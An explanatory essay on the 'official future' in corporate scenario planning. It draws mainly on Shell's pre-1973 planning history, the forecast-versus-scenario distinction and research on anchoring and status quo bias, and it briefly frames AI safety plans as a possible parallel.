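# The "official future" in corporate scenario planning, and whether AI safety plans have one

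## Planning at Shell before scenarios

In scenario planning, an organisation's planners write several accounts of how the world around it might develop, and its managers test their decisions against each one. The best-known version comes from the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell, where a small team developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The team wanted Shell to stop relying on its "official future", the single, untested picture of the future on which an organisation bases its plans and budgets. Shell expected demand for oil to keep growing and cheap crude to keep meeting it. The team presented scenarios of a supply crisis to Shell's top managers a year before Arab producers imposed an oil embargo on Western countries in October 1973. Within weeks of the embargo, crude rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11, according to Shell's anniversary history (2013).

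People who work on AI safety also have to plan for a future they cannot predict well. They use the term "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI safety plan sets out what a developer, government or research group would do to keep such AI from causing a catastrophe. Some of these plans assume that transformative AI will arrive in a world much like today's. That assumption may be an official future like Shell's, and so the same mistake, or it may be a simplification that planners can defend.

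### From the well to the petrol station

Pierre Wack, the French economist who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, gives the fullest first-hand account of the company's planning in *Scenarios* (1985). For ten years after the Second World War, he recalls, Shell concentrated on physical planning. It had to expand production and build tankers, depots, pipelines and refineries. The hard part was scheduling, since a new oil field is of little use without ships to carry the crude and a refinery to process it. From 1955 to 1965 financial considerations became more important, but mostly in planning individual projects.

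Wack gives typical figures of five years to bring a new oil facility into service and fifteen to recover its cost. A refinery that managers approved in 1965 would therefore open around 1970 and would not have earned back its cost before 1980. If demand fell short, they could not recover the money by dismantling the refinery. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) points out that most large capital investments are irreversible in this way, so an abrupt change in politics or markets can leave a company with huge sunk costs. Waiting for better information was also risky, because a company without capacity loses customers to one that has it. Every large order therefore depended on a guess about the world ten or more years ahead, whether or not anyone wrote the guess down.

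For two decades, oil demand was easy to forecast. Wack describes the oil industry before 1973 as the steadiest grower of all the major industries. He says the consuming countries' oil imports rose by about one million barrels a day each year for many years, and then by about two million for a long time. With such steady growth, a company that had built a refinery too early only had to wait for demand to catch up.

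Managers had little reason to look outside the industry. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes the oil companies of the time as "logistical machines" that took demand to be predictable and saw their main job as getting oil to the customer efficiently. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work. Kees van der Heijden, who later led Shell's scenario team, told a reunion in 2002 that people today could not believe how inward-looking companies had been in the 1960s, according to *The man who saw the future*, journalist Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business.

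### The Unified Planning Machinery

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a worldwide system for planning the whole chain from oil in the ground through tankers and refineries to petrol stations. It covered six years, the first in detail and the next five in outline. Wilkinson and Kupers describe it as a computer-driven system meant to bring discipline to the company's cash-flow planning, and they note that model-based financial forecasting was very fashionable at the time.

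According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, the machinery was a linear-programming model. Linear programming is a mathematical technique for finding the best combination of many quantities, for instance the cheapest set of shipments, within fixed limits. In a model of this type, planners normally feed in the demand they expect, along with the capacity of each ship and refinery, and the computer works out who should supply whom. The answer can be excellent as logistics and still rest on a wrong demand figure, because nothing in the calculation tests that figure. (*Ghost in a Shell* has the model producing five-year forecasts where Wack has six years. The difference may only be whether one counts the detailed first year.)

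Wack judged that managers had "unconsciously" designed the system for a familiar, predictable world of "more of the same". In his account, they built it to coordinate an expansion and took that expansion as a premise, though nobody at Shell had argued that the 1970s would resemble the 1960s.

The six-year horizon was a more obvious defect. If a refinery takes five years to build, a six-year plan covers the construction and perhaps one year of operation, but almost none of the time in which the refinery has to pay for itself. Shell's executives soon saw that many of their commitments ran well past six years. Wilkinson and Kupers add that the system got a lot wrong even within the six years.

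### Davidson, Newland and Wack

Also in 1965, Jimmy Davidson, the head of economics and planning in Shell's exploration and production division, asked a company veteran, Ted Newland, to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland remembered being given a cubicle on the 18th floor of the London headquarters and told to think about the future, with little indication of what anyone wanted from him. Davidson became Shell's first overall head of planning in 1967 and used that position to protect the work. His view of politics also shaped it. *Epilogue*, a chapter on the leaders of Shell's scenario team, quotes a 1967 study of business risk in which he held that governments "do not act capriciously" and that internal and external forces motivate them. If that is right, a planner can study what a government wants and form some idea of what it will do.

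Wack headed planning at Shell Française, the French operating company. He had edited a magazine and studied with the mystic Georges Gurdjieff, and he later burned incense in his London office. Davidson brought him to London around 1971 to win the attention of the most senior executives, which Newland's papers had not reliably done. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked beside Wack, is a useful check on the admiring accounts. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, calls Wack a formidable presenter but finds him less ready to absorb pessimistic views about economies and societies.

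Both Newland and Wack learned from Herman Kahn, an American defence analyst. In the late 1940s, at the RAND Corporation, Kahn began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and the screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios. Kahn later applied the technique to business at the Hudson Institute. By the mid-1960s, according to Kleiner, his method had become mechanical, with dozens of possible forecasts, many of them from mainframe computers. Keith Mackrell, a later planning coordinator, recalls in *A Unique Legacy*, a chapter of the 2014 book *Essence of Scenarios*, that in 1967 Shell's economists and planners put up "complete resistance" to the technique, which they regarded as artificial.

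### The Year 2000 study and the Horizon Year exercise

Shell's first response to the short horizon was a set of experimental studies of the business environment in the year 2000. Newland delivered a report with that title. *Ghost in a Shell* describes a 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute, under Kahn, to test the idea of "growth forever". The exercise produced two worlds. In one, trade stayed free, there were enough raw materials, and multinational companies dominated world production by the end of the century. In the other, producing countries held back supply, Western governments took control of energy, and the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them.

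It is not certain who took part. *Ghost in a Shell* places both Newland and Wack at the 1967 exercise, but Jefferson dates Newland's close involvement with the Hudson Institute from 1968 and says Wack joined him only in 1971. *Ghost in a Shell* also gives these two worlds the names of scenarios that Jefferson dates to 1974, so its archival account of the first exercise may include some later material.

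According to Wack, one of the studies concluded that expansion could not continue. It predicted that the oil market would switch from a buyers' market, in which sellers compete for customers, to a sellers' market, with major breaks in the price of oil and a change in how oil competed with other fuels. It also said that the major oil companies could become so large and heavily committed that, like the dinosaurs, they would fail to adjust to sudden change.

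Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead, in an exercise called Horizon Year Planning. Wack's team in France used it to try Kahn's approach. They picked two uncertainties. One was how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil there, would become available. The other was whether France would keep an oil regime that favoured national companies and severely limited Shell's market share, or would open its market to conform with European Community policy. Two possibilities for each made four combinations. Planning for all four in the usual detail would have almost quadrupled the workload. The team also found that the combinations did not help much, because they led to obvious and conflicting strategies and gave managers no basis for choosing between them.

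Across the company as a whole, the exercise confirmed the Year 2000 study. The main findings, in Wack's list, were these:

- The oil market, for years a market with too much oil, would become a sellers' market.
- The industry would soon have virtually no spare capacity, meaning wells that could pump more at short notice.
- The Middle East, and the Arabian Gulf in particular, would have to supply whatever oil the rest of the world could not.
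- If the Middle East met that demand, its reserve-production ratio would fall sharply. This ratio is the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of output: reserves of 60 billion barrels last 60 years at one billion a year and 20 years at three billion.
- The producers would not let output climb that high. Arab countries would want their one valuable resource to last, and by limiting production the Gulf producers could corner the world energy market for perhaps 10 to 15 years.
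- Only something close to a sustained worldwide depression could keep demand low enough to prevent substantially higher prices.

Much of this is arithmetic about demand, wells and reserves, and any large oil company had the figures to do it. Predicting that governments would choose to leave oil in the ground took judgement, but Shell's planners were not alone in that either. *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a BP study from around 1967 that predicted a supply constraint from the actions of OPEC, which the oil-exporting countries had formed in 1960. Kleiner writes that Newland and Wack believed everybody in the industry knew the old oil regime was about to end, but nobody was prepared to do anything about it. Wack published his list twelve years after the embargo, so he probably tidied it somewhat in hindsight. But if the industry did know the regime was ending, Shell's planners needed a way to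 make managers act on the facts they had more than they needed new ones.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. "Demand for oil will grow by 7% a year" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 70% chance that it will grow by at least 5%". Forecasts appeal to planners because a planner who has one can size the tanker fleet to match it. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are reasonably accurate more often than not. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow's world will be much like today's. In most years they are right, so managers learn to rely on forecasts, which then fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most.

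Wack's evidence is the record of the best-known economic forecasters in the United States, which Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had followed since 1970. They did well for more than half of the period but were badly wrong four times, at turning points in growth or inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack chose his examples to make a case, and a defender of forecasting could answer that a good forecaster gives a range instead of a single number.

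In January 1971 Shell produced a paper titled *A Probabilistic Approach to the Forecasting of Upstream-Government Take on Crude Oil Exports*. It included a section on how to write scenarios, yet Jefferson reports that it apparently treated oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985, as inconceivable. Within about three years the price was more than three times the 1985 figure. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10 to $12, though the only evidence is his own recollection half a century later. Shell's planners had already pointed to major breaks in the oil price in the Year 2000 study, yet in this paper the price barely moved.

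A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, which planners normally use alongside others and do not offer as a prediction. Usage varies a good deal, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) draws on more than 400 full and partial definitions from the literature. The word can mislead, because in film-making a scenario is a detailed plan for a production. *The Essence of the Shell Art*, another chapter on Shell's method, describes a scenario in strategic planning as the opposite of a plan. Changing one number in a forecast does not produce a scenario in the full sense. Cornelius and colleagues regard oil at $20 and oil at $40 as alternative forecasts under different assumptions. A scenario has to include the events and choices that would lead to the price, so that a reader can follow the causes and disagree with them.

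Newland and Wack also declined to attach probabilities to their scenarios, as American practitioners tended to, or to write about the future they would have liked, as some French ones did. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, they mainly required a scenario to be plausible. The drawback of using several scenarios instead of a single forecast is that no strategy does best in all of them. Managers can't simply look for the best plan and also need a rule for choosing among strategies, such as betting on the most likely scenario or paying extra to stay flexible.

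Shell moved to scenarios cautiously. In 1971, the first year of scenario work, the company kept using the Unified Planning Machinery for its actual plans. In 1972 it extended scenarios to the central offices and some of the large national companies. In 1973 it recommended them to the whole group and began to phase out the machinery.

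## What an official future is

People now use the phrase "official future" to describe events that predate it. Wack's 1985 article on Shell's early scenarios refers instead to an "implicit worldview" among the company's managers, which he sums up as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". He thought every company had one. During a sabbatical in Japan, he noticed that managers at Nippon Steel saw the steel market differently from managers at Usinor, the French steelmaker, and that the two companies had different priorities as a result. Both groups acted rationally, given how they saw the market.

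### The origin of the phrase

Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, uses the phrase "official future" in *The Art of the Long View*, a guide to scenario planning first published in 1991. In *Planning for Multiple Futures*, a review of the 1996 edition, O'Keefe (2000) reports that Schwartz meant the scenario an organisation thinks most likely or most wants. An organisation that plans only for that scenario does not test its strategies against others or look for signs that a different one is coming.

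Schwartz illustrates scenarios with a story from ancient Egypt. Three rivers fed the Nile, and the annual flood depended on which had received the most rain. If it was the White Nile, the flood was mild and late, and crops were poor. The Blue Nile brought a good harvest, and the Atbara brought a catastrophe. Each spring, temple priests upstream checked the colour of the water to see which river was dominant, and reported to the pharaoh. If a pharaoh had assumed a Blue Nile year, planned his taxes and public works around it, and sent nobody to look at the river, that assumption would have been his official future.

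The journalist Art Kleiner used the phrase in the title of an article, "The End of the Official Future", in the March/April 1992 issue of the magazine *Garbage*. Schwartz's book lists the article in its select bibliography, *Scenario Planning*. It isn't clear whether Schwartz, Kleiner or somebody at Shell used the phrase first. O'Keefe reviewed a later edition of the book, so his review does not show that the phrase was already in the 1991 text.

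Kleiner discussed why Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, was not building any more nuclear power plants. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the company's Humboldt Bay plant started in 1963 and closed in 1976, after the discovery of an earthquake fault nearby, and political obstacles to licensing put investors off nuclear plants in general. This history only suggests that the utility's planners had taken a nuclear expansion for granted, because it does not show what they believed in the 1960s or whether any of them questioned it.

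Later writers applied the idea well beyond companies. In an essay published a year after Donald Trump's 2016 election, Nils Gilman held that any human group, from a family to a country, has shared and usually unstated assumptions about what will happen. He argued that the official future of the period since the Cold War had collapsed.

In their history of Shell's scenarios, Wilkinson and Kupers equate the "official" view with the business-as-usual outlook and call it "implicit and unarticulated". They attribute this to how the company was organised. Shell had two parent companies, one British and one Dutch, and a committee of managing directors instead of a chief executive, and its national companies had considerable autonomy. Decisions therefore needed consensus, and managers could not easily argue with a view that nobody had written down. The word "official" is a little misleading, since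 an official future may not appear in any document.

### A definition with four conditions

These uses do not match exactly. Schwartz's official future can be a scenario that managers have consciously picked, while Gilman's assumptions mostly go unstated. An encyclopedia-style entry, *Scenario planning* on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives a narrower popular sense: a straight-line graph of current trends, often from the accounting department. A definition with four conditions covers the core of all of them:

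- There is one picture of the future. A company that has worked out what it would do under both growth and decline does not have an official future about growth.
- People across the organisation share it, so the managers who order tankers and the managers who build refineries plan for the same world without having to discuss it.
- Decisions rely on it. Managers have spent money, or held it back, in a way that makes sense only if the picture is roughly right.
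- Nobody has tested it, meaning that nobody has seriously asked what would make it wrong and what the organisation would then do differently.

An official future can be correct. For two decades Shell's managers were right that demand for oil would keep growing, but this belief was still an official future because they had never had to argue for it. An official future can also include a break from the past. If a start-up's hiring plan requires its engineers to make a breakthrough next year, and nobody has asked what happens if they don't, the breakthrough is part of the company's official future.

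Testing is the hardest of the four conditions to apply, since almost any planner can claim to have considered the alternatives. Herman Kahn, the defence analyst whose scenarios Wack and Newland had studied, suggested a standard in a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He said that the forecasters at RAND in its heyday may have been wrong, but they had thought through the objections so systematically that outsiders almost never raised a new one. He contrasted them with the promoters of Atoms for Peace, the American programme of 1953 for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Experts had predicted that the programme would help nuclear weapons to spread, Kahn said, and its promoters never bothered to check. Kahn was praising his own former colleagues, so his account of RAND may be generous. The standard is still useful, because it depends on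 the objections planners looked for, not on whether their forecasts came true.

*Killing the Official Future*, an article in *Research-Technology Management*, describes a way to make an organisation's picture of the future explicit. Consultants hold short interviews with decision makers and front-line managers about the trends they see, the strategies that have worked before and their ideas for the future. Typically, at least half of the people interviewed recognise the same 6 to 10 trends, and another 20 to 30 trends come up more than once. The consultants then report the list to the organisation. This is a sensible way to find out which views people share, but it is less good at finding out which views decisions rely on, because managers can describe one future in an interview and sign contracts that depend on another.

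The same article also shows how easily a critic can replace one untested picture of the future with another. When Apple was rumoured to be developing an electric car, a former chief executive of General Motors said that Apple did not know what it was getting into. The article attributes his view to the industry's official future, in which people drive their own cars. It then calls it "clear" that buyers will come to value access and connectivity over ownership and performance, and invites readers to bet on the outsider. Apple gave up the project in 2024 without having sold a car. The former chief executive may have been right for poor reasons, but the article's prediction needed as much scrutiny as his.

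### Forecasts, baselines and goals

An official future can contain forecasts, but it usually also contains many assumptions that nobody thinks to forecast. Shell's planners forecast demand, but the refinery programme depended just as much on the belief that producing countries would keep pumping whatever their customers ordered.

Kahn's "surprise-free" projection is easier to confuse with an official future, because the two can have identical contents. A surprise-free projection describes what happens if current trends continue and the forecaster's own expectations hold. Kahn and Anthony Wiener used such projections in *The Year 2000* (1967) and set other possibilities beside them. Time's review, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, described the result as "a multiple hypothesis of the future". Kahn and Wiener judged home computers and $20 battery-run televisions probable by the end of the century, and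 thought control less likely but possible. They also considered political stability likely over the next 33 years.

A surprise-free projection is labeled as such and presented alongside alternatives, so readers know it is one case among several. Wack wrote that the surprise-free scenario "rarely comes to pass", yet he considered it essential and included one in Shell's 1971 set. However, Shaping Tomorrow's guide to methods for futurists lists as a disadvantage of scenarios that non-experts may mistake one for the official future.

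Economists use a business-as-usual baseline to measure the effect of a policy. To estimate what a carbon tax would achieve, for example, they compare projected emissions under the tax with a baseline that assumes no tax. They do not need to believe that governments will do nothing. If a power company then uses the baseline to decide how many coal plants to build, without asking how likely it is, the baseline has become the company's official future.

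A goal is a future that people want and work towards, and they can pursue it while expecting to fall short. It becomes an official future when their plan relies on achieving it, for instance when a company borrows against sales that it only hopes to make. O'Keefe's summary of Schwartz blurs this distinction slightly by including the future an organisation most desires among official futures.

### Stipulated and untested assumptions

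Planners cannot question everything at once. To work out how many tankers a company needs, they have to assume a level of demand. An analyst who says "suppose demand grows by 7% a year" stipulates this growth rate, adopting it openly for the sake of the analysis without claiming it is true. In nearcasting, an approach to AI strategy, analysts similarly stipulate that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise like today's.

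The conclusion of such an analysis has the form "if demand grows by 7%, order forty tankers", but a shipping department needs an instruction without the "if". The planner can justify one by giving reasons to believe that demand will grow by about 7%, or by showing that forty tankers would be a reasonable order even if it doesn't. If the department orders the ships without either justification, the stipulation has become an untested assumption, even though nothing in the original analysis was wrong.

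One example comes from the *Daedalus* discussion in *Toward the Year 2000*, where the scientist Roger Revelle recalled that a planning commission had predicted in 1935 that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. By 1965 it already had 190 million. The man who organised the commission's reports had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. According to Revelle, everybody accepted the prediction and ignored the condition. Birth rates rose, so strictly speaking the conditional forecast was never refuted.

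A written condition is therefore not enough to keep a forecast from becoming an official future. If nobody reads it again, it only gives the forecaster an excuse. Someone has to monitor the condition and have the authority to reopen the plan. If a school-building programme had relied on the 1935 figure, for example, its managers could have checked the birth rate every year and decided in advance how large a rise would make them revise their plans.

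Writing down alternatives can fail in the same way. In a strategy+business article, Kleiner describes helping an internet service provider draw up four scenarios at the height of the dot-com bubble. Three showed easy success. In the fourth, which the group called "Gruel", venture capital for internet companies dried up. Preparing for it would have meant building cash reserves, spending less and looking for short-term revenue. Kleiner could not persuade his clients to take Gruel more seriously, and the company did not survive. He tells the story with hindsight, and the company might have failed anyway. But by his account, the clients made decisions for only the good scenarios, so in practice easy success was still their official future.

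### Plans for a future that nobody believes in

According to Kleiner, Wack and Newland believed that the whole oil industry knew the old regime was ending. If they were right, it seems odd to speak of a shared picture, because a company can hardly take for granted a future its own managers no longer believe in.

An organisation can have an official future that few of its managers believe in, because a plan's assumptions depend on what must be true for the plan to work, whatever its managers think. A manager may privately expect an oil crisis and still sign the order for a refinery that will pay for itself only if crude stays cheap. The manager may be unsure when the crisis will come, fear losing customers to a rival that keeps building, or not want to be the one who stops the expansion. If enough managers reason like this, the organisation acts on a shared working assumption that few of them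 would defend.

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe something similar to the official future. They use the term "ghost scenario" for the often implicit future that an organisation's current investments and strategies assume. Planners can find it by asking in what kind of world each investment would pay off.

The oil industry was probably not a pure case of this, though. Kleiner also writes that most oil executives then expected tensions in the Middle East to subside soon because Western-dominated stability had always won out before. His two statements are hard to reconcile unless executives believed that the regime would end eventually but not yet. Wack, too, describes the expansionist view as the prevailing one at Shell. Probably some managers believed in continued expansion, others doubted it, and both groups worked from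 the same budget.

Conversely, a company can announce a future that it does not plan for. Futures Garden's *Official future*, an entry in a futurist's online notebook, reserves the term for a future that an organisation states publicly. Its example is a carmaker that publishes a timeline and a video about self-driving cars to please shareholders and the public, whatever its managers believe. The entry favours a different name for the assumptions people actually hold, and places the danger in mistaking one for the other. That is a reasonable use of "official", but it differs from the sense that matters for planning. If the carmaker's factories and loans all depend on people continuing to buy and drive ordinary cars, then its official future in the planning sense is one of ordinary cars, even though its publicity video shows self-driving ones.

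### Forecasts that assumed continuity

Wack's evidence for how strongly people expect more of the same includes a survey of executives that Dean Ammer reported in *Harvard Business Review* in early 1971. As Wack reproduces it, the panel expected the following for the American economy in the 1970s:

| | 1960s | Panel's expectation for the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation per year | 3% | nearly 4.5% |
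| Average unemployment | about 5% | perhaps 5.5% |
| Growth in industrial production over the decade | 60% | 55% |

The executives also thought that recessions would stay mild, probably no worse than the one in 1960–61, when industrial production fell by 9%. Each forecast in the table is slightly gloomier than the figure for the 1960s. The panel was also slightly more pessimistic about inflation than economists were. But American consumer prices rose by about 7% a year on average in the 1970s, and unemployment reached 9% in 1975. The survey is good evidence that executives shared a picture of the future, but it does not show how much any particular company's budget depended on it.

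Another of Wack's examples is a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. He says the company spent more than most on studying the future and was well respected for its professionalism. The forecast gave a range instead of a single number, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. The company's forecasters had lived through the embargo five years earlier, so they knew the oil market could change abruptly. They allowed for the trend being faster or slower than expected, but not enough for the possibility that it would end.

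The errors that Stephen McNees found in American economic forecasts suggest that this mistake lies in expecting too little change, whether good or bad. In 1973 and early 1974, forecasters did not see a recession coming, and they then misread it as a passing "energy spasm". In 1977 and early 1978, they missed the rise in inflation that followed. Both errors look like optimism, which Wilkinson and Kupers consider part of what lies behind the official view. But during the 1980 recession, forecasters underestimated the strength of the early recovery, and in 1981 and early 1982 they underestimated both how much inflation would slow and how deep the recession would be. Optimism does not explain the errors about the recovery and slowing inflation.

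The case for assuming continuity is still a serious one, since forecasts that do so are right in most years. Wack himself quotes the sociologist William Ogburn, who wrote that "revolutions are rare and evolution is the rule". A company that plans for a break every year will nearly always be wrong, and it will lose business to competitors that keep building.

Whether a company should rely on a forecast depends on how much it would lose if the forecast were wrong, as well as on how often the forecast is right. Suppose a company plans for continuity, is right in nine periods out of ten, and earns $10 million more than a cautious rival each time it is right. Those nine periods put it $90 million ahead, but if the one failure costs it $200 million more than it costs the rival, it ends up $110 million behind. An oil trader who can sell tomorrow risks little by assuming that next month will be like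 this one. Shell risked more by assuming continuity when it built a refinery, because it could not back out as easily.

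## Why expectations stay close to the present

People often have good reason to expect next year to resemble this one. But their estimates also stay close to a starting point even when it tells them nothing (anchoring), and they favour an existing arrangement over alternatives they would otherwise have chosen (status quo bias). *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) combines the two in the phrase "status quo anchoring". Anchoring distorts an estimate, such as how much oil the world will want in ten years. Status quo bias distorts a choice, such as whether to keep building refineries, and can do so even when the estimate is good. An organisation can also keep planning around an outdated view of the future when none of its managers makes either error.

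### Anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65, although the subjects had no reason to think the wheel's number was relevant. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

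An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Students who saw the numbers in descending order, starting with 8 × 7 × 6, gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw them in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

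Planners do something similar when they start from a best estimate and put a range around it. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman review, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside them about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this partly to anchoring on the best estimate. The oil company whose 1978 demand forecast gave too narrow a range may have made the same mistake.

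Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it, and varied only the listing price they gave them. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in listing price moved the average valuation by $14,550, or 48.5% of the difference. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. It is 36% for the wheel of fortune, and a later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, puts it at 67% for professional agents. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that expert negotiators often fell back on the asking price when other pricing information was hard to work through.

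The property studies are weaker evidence of error than the wheel experiment. Sellers usually know something about their own house, so it may be sensible for an agent to give the listing price some weight.

Anchoring of factual estimates has replicated very well. In Many Labs, a large 2014 replication project, 36 groups of participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a high or a low number. Anchoring was among the strongest effects the project tested. The evidence that anchors affect what people will pay is less secure. In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues reported that people with higher social security numbers put a higher price on a bottle of wine. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) cites one successful replication of this result and two studies that challenge it.

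Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. This fits the multiplication task well, since the students had a partial product and no time to go further. It fits the wheel of fortune less well. If people had only stopped too soon, paying them for accuracy should have led some of them to adjust further, but the payments did not reduce the effect.

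Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed another explanation, selective accessibility, in 1997. Someone asked whether the African share is above or below 65% briefly supposes that it might be 65% and recalls facts that would fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate. Someone who starts from 10% thinks instead of all the members in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Both people may reason sensibly, but they start from different facts, so trying harder does not help much. The two explanations are compatible, and each probably covers some cases.

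### Status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. One question asked them to choose among four investments for money they had inherited. Some inherited cash, while others inherited a portfolio already largely in one of the four investments, which they could move at almost no cost. Of the students who started with cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. That share rose to 47% when the inheritance was already largely in municipal bonds and fell to 21% when it was largely in one of the other investments.

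Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled several such questions to estimate the size of the effect. If N is the share of people who choose an option when none of the options is the present one, then:

- 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo.
- 0.83N choose it when another option is the status quo.

If two options are equally popular, N is 0.5, so the status quo gets about 59% and the other option about 41%. The advantage is largest for unpopular options. The formula predicts that 17% of people would choose an option already in place even if nobody would choose it otherwise.

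The students had no money at stake, and the groups were small for any single option. However, Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, and found strong support for the bias in three of them, including one about how to divide a safety budget. The bias did not clearly reappear in the fourth, a choice of car colour.

Another of the original questions is closer to Shell's position. Students leased aircraft for a regional airline for two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. Before each decision, they received a forecast of good or bad business conditions. In the version with the clearest result, 62% of students who got the bad forecast in the first year leased a large fleet, compared with 79% of those who got it in the second year, after a good forecast. Only two of the four versions of this question gave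 statistically significant results, and one leaned slightly the other way. If managers behave like the students in the clearest version, giving them a better forecast will not be enough to change their plans.

In one question it is hard to tell the two biases apart. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide water between a town and nearby farmers in a drought. They learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought:

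| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Students' average allocation (acre-feet) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

The old figure may have anchored their estimate of what the town needed, or they may have preferred to leave the arrangement alone or assumed that the last commissioner knew what he was doing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that the status quo generally works as a psychological anchor, but they also list causes that do not involve a starting number. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so a change that is better in one way and worse in another looks like a bad deal. They also regret a bad outcome more when it follows from something they did than from doing nothing.

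Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the real health plan choices of 9,185 Harvard employees. Only 3% to 4% switched plans in most years. New employees had no existing plan, so they served as a comparison group. Among people aged 42 to 51, 23% of recent enrollees chose the standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, but 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were still in it. For the two groups to match, employees would have had to switch about ten times as often as they did.

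Some of this may have been reasonable, because most of the alternatives were health maintenance organisations, which normally limit members to the organisation's doctors. A long-standing employee who switched could lose their family doctor. A cheaper Blue Cross plan that still let members choose their own doctor appeared in 1985, and 466 members of the standard plan moved to it immediately.

American university staff could change how they split new retirement contributions between bonds and stocks every year at no cost, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, and only a third thought their original split had been an informed choice. However, new and long-standing savers of the same age chose fairly similar splits, which makes it difficult to show that the people who never changed were biased.

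### When no manager is biased

An organisation can keep planning for an outdated future even if everyone in it judges and chooses well. One reason is the way budgets carry over. Managers have to argue for new spending, but last year's spending tends to continue unless somebody objects. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that governments spent far less than 1% of public programme funds on reviewing the programmes, and that many old programmes would have little chance of approval as new proposals.

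The planning process can have the same effect. In his retirement talks to Shell's managing directors, Wack borrowed the phrase "corporate rain dance" for the yearly planning ritual, which, like a rain dance, doesn't change what happens but is used to explain everything that follows. Wilkinson and Kupers write that large forecasting models can lead to "model lock-in", because they are expensive to build and their basic assumptions are hard to change. Shell built a model of world energy for its 2007 scenarios, but it did not fit the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewables, which all came within a few years.

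Past investment can also make it rational to continue a project. Suppose a refinery costs $100 million, and managers have spent $70 million when they learn that it will earn only $50 million. They should still finish it, because spending another $30 million will bring in $50 million. A company with many half-built refineries may therefore keep building for a boom it no longer expects. It makes a mistake only if it continues because of the money it has already spent. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the American Bureau of Reclamation, which had never halted a dam once construction had begun, even when safety flaws were found. They also mention the aircraft maker Lockheed, whose shares rose 18% the day after it announced the end of its unprofitable L-1011 airliner.

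Career incentives also keep managers' expectations close to the present. A manager who reverses a decision suggests that the original was poor. A manager who stops building five years before a slump will look wrong for five years, which may be longer than he stays in the job. If he keeps building and the slump comes, he can at least point out that every competitor did the same.

Finally, a decentralised company like Shell needs its managers to agree before it can change course. Suppose four of ten directors expect demand to keep growing, three expect producers to cut supply, and three expect a recession. Six of the ten think growth will end, but they disagree about how to prepare. Growth is still the most common expectation, so the company plans for it.

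### Which of these is an official future?

Anchoring can explain some of the numbers in an official future. The executives surveyed in early 1971 may have started from the figures for the 1960s and adjusted them too little. But careful forecasters with good reasons to expect continuity would have given similar answers, so the survey can't show that anchoring was the cause.

The analogy is looser in other respects. The wheel of fortune gave people a number that had nothing to do with the question, while twenty years of rising oil sales are evidence about next year's sales. A laboratory anchor is also a single value, whereas an official future is a model of how the world works. (Wack called such a model in a manager's mind a "microcosm".) Shell's planners could have raised or lowered their demand forecast substantially without questioning their assumption that producing countries would keep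 pumping.

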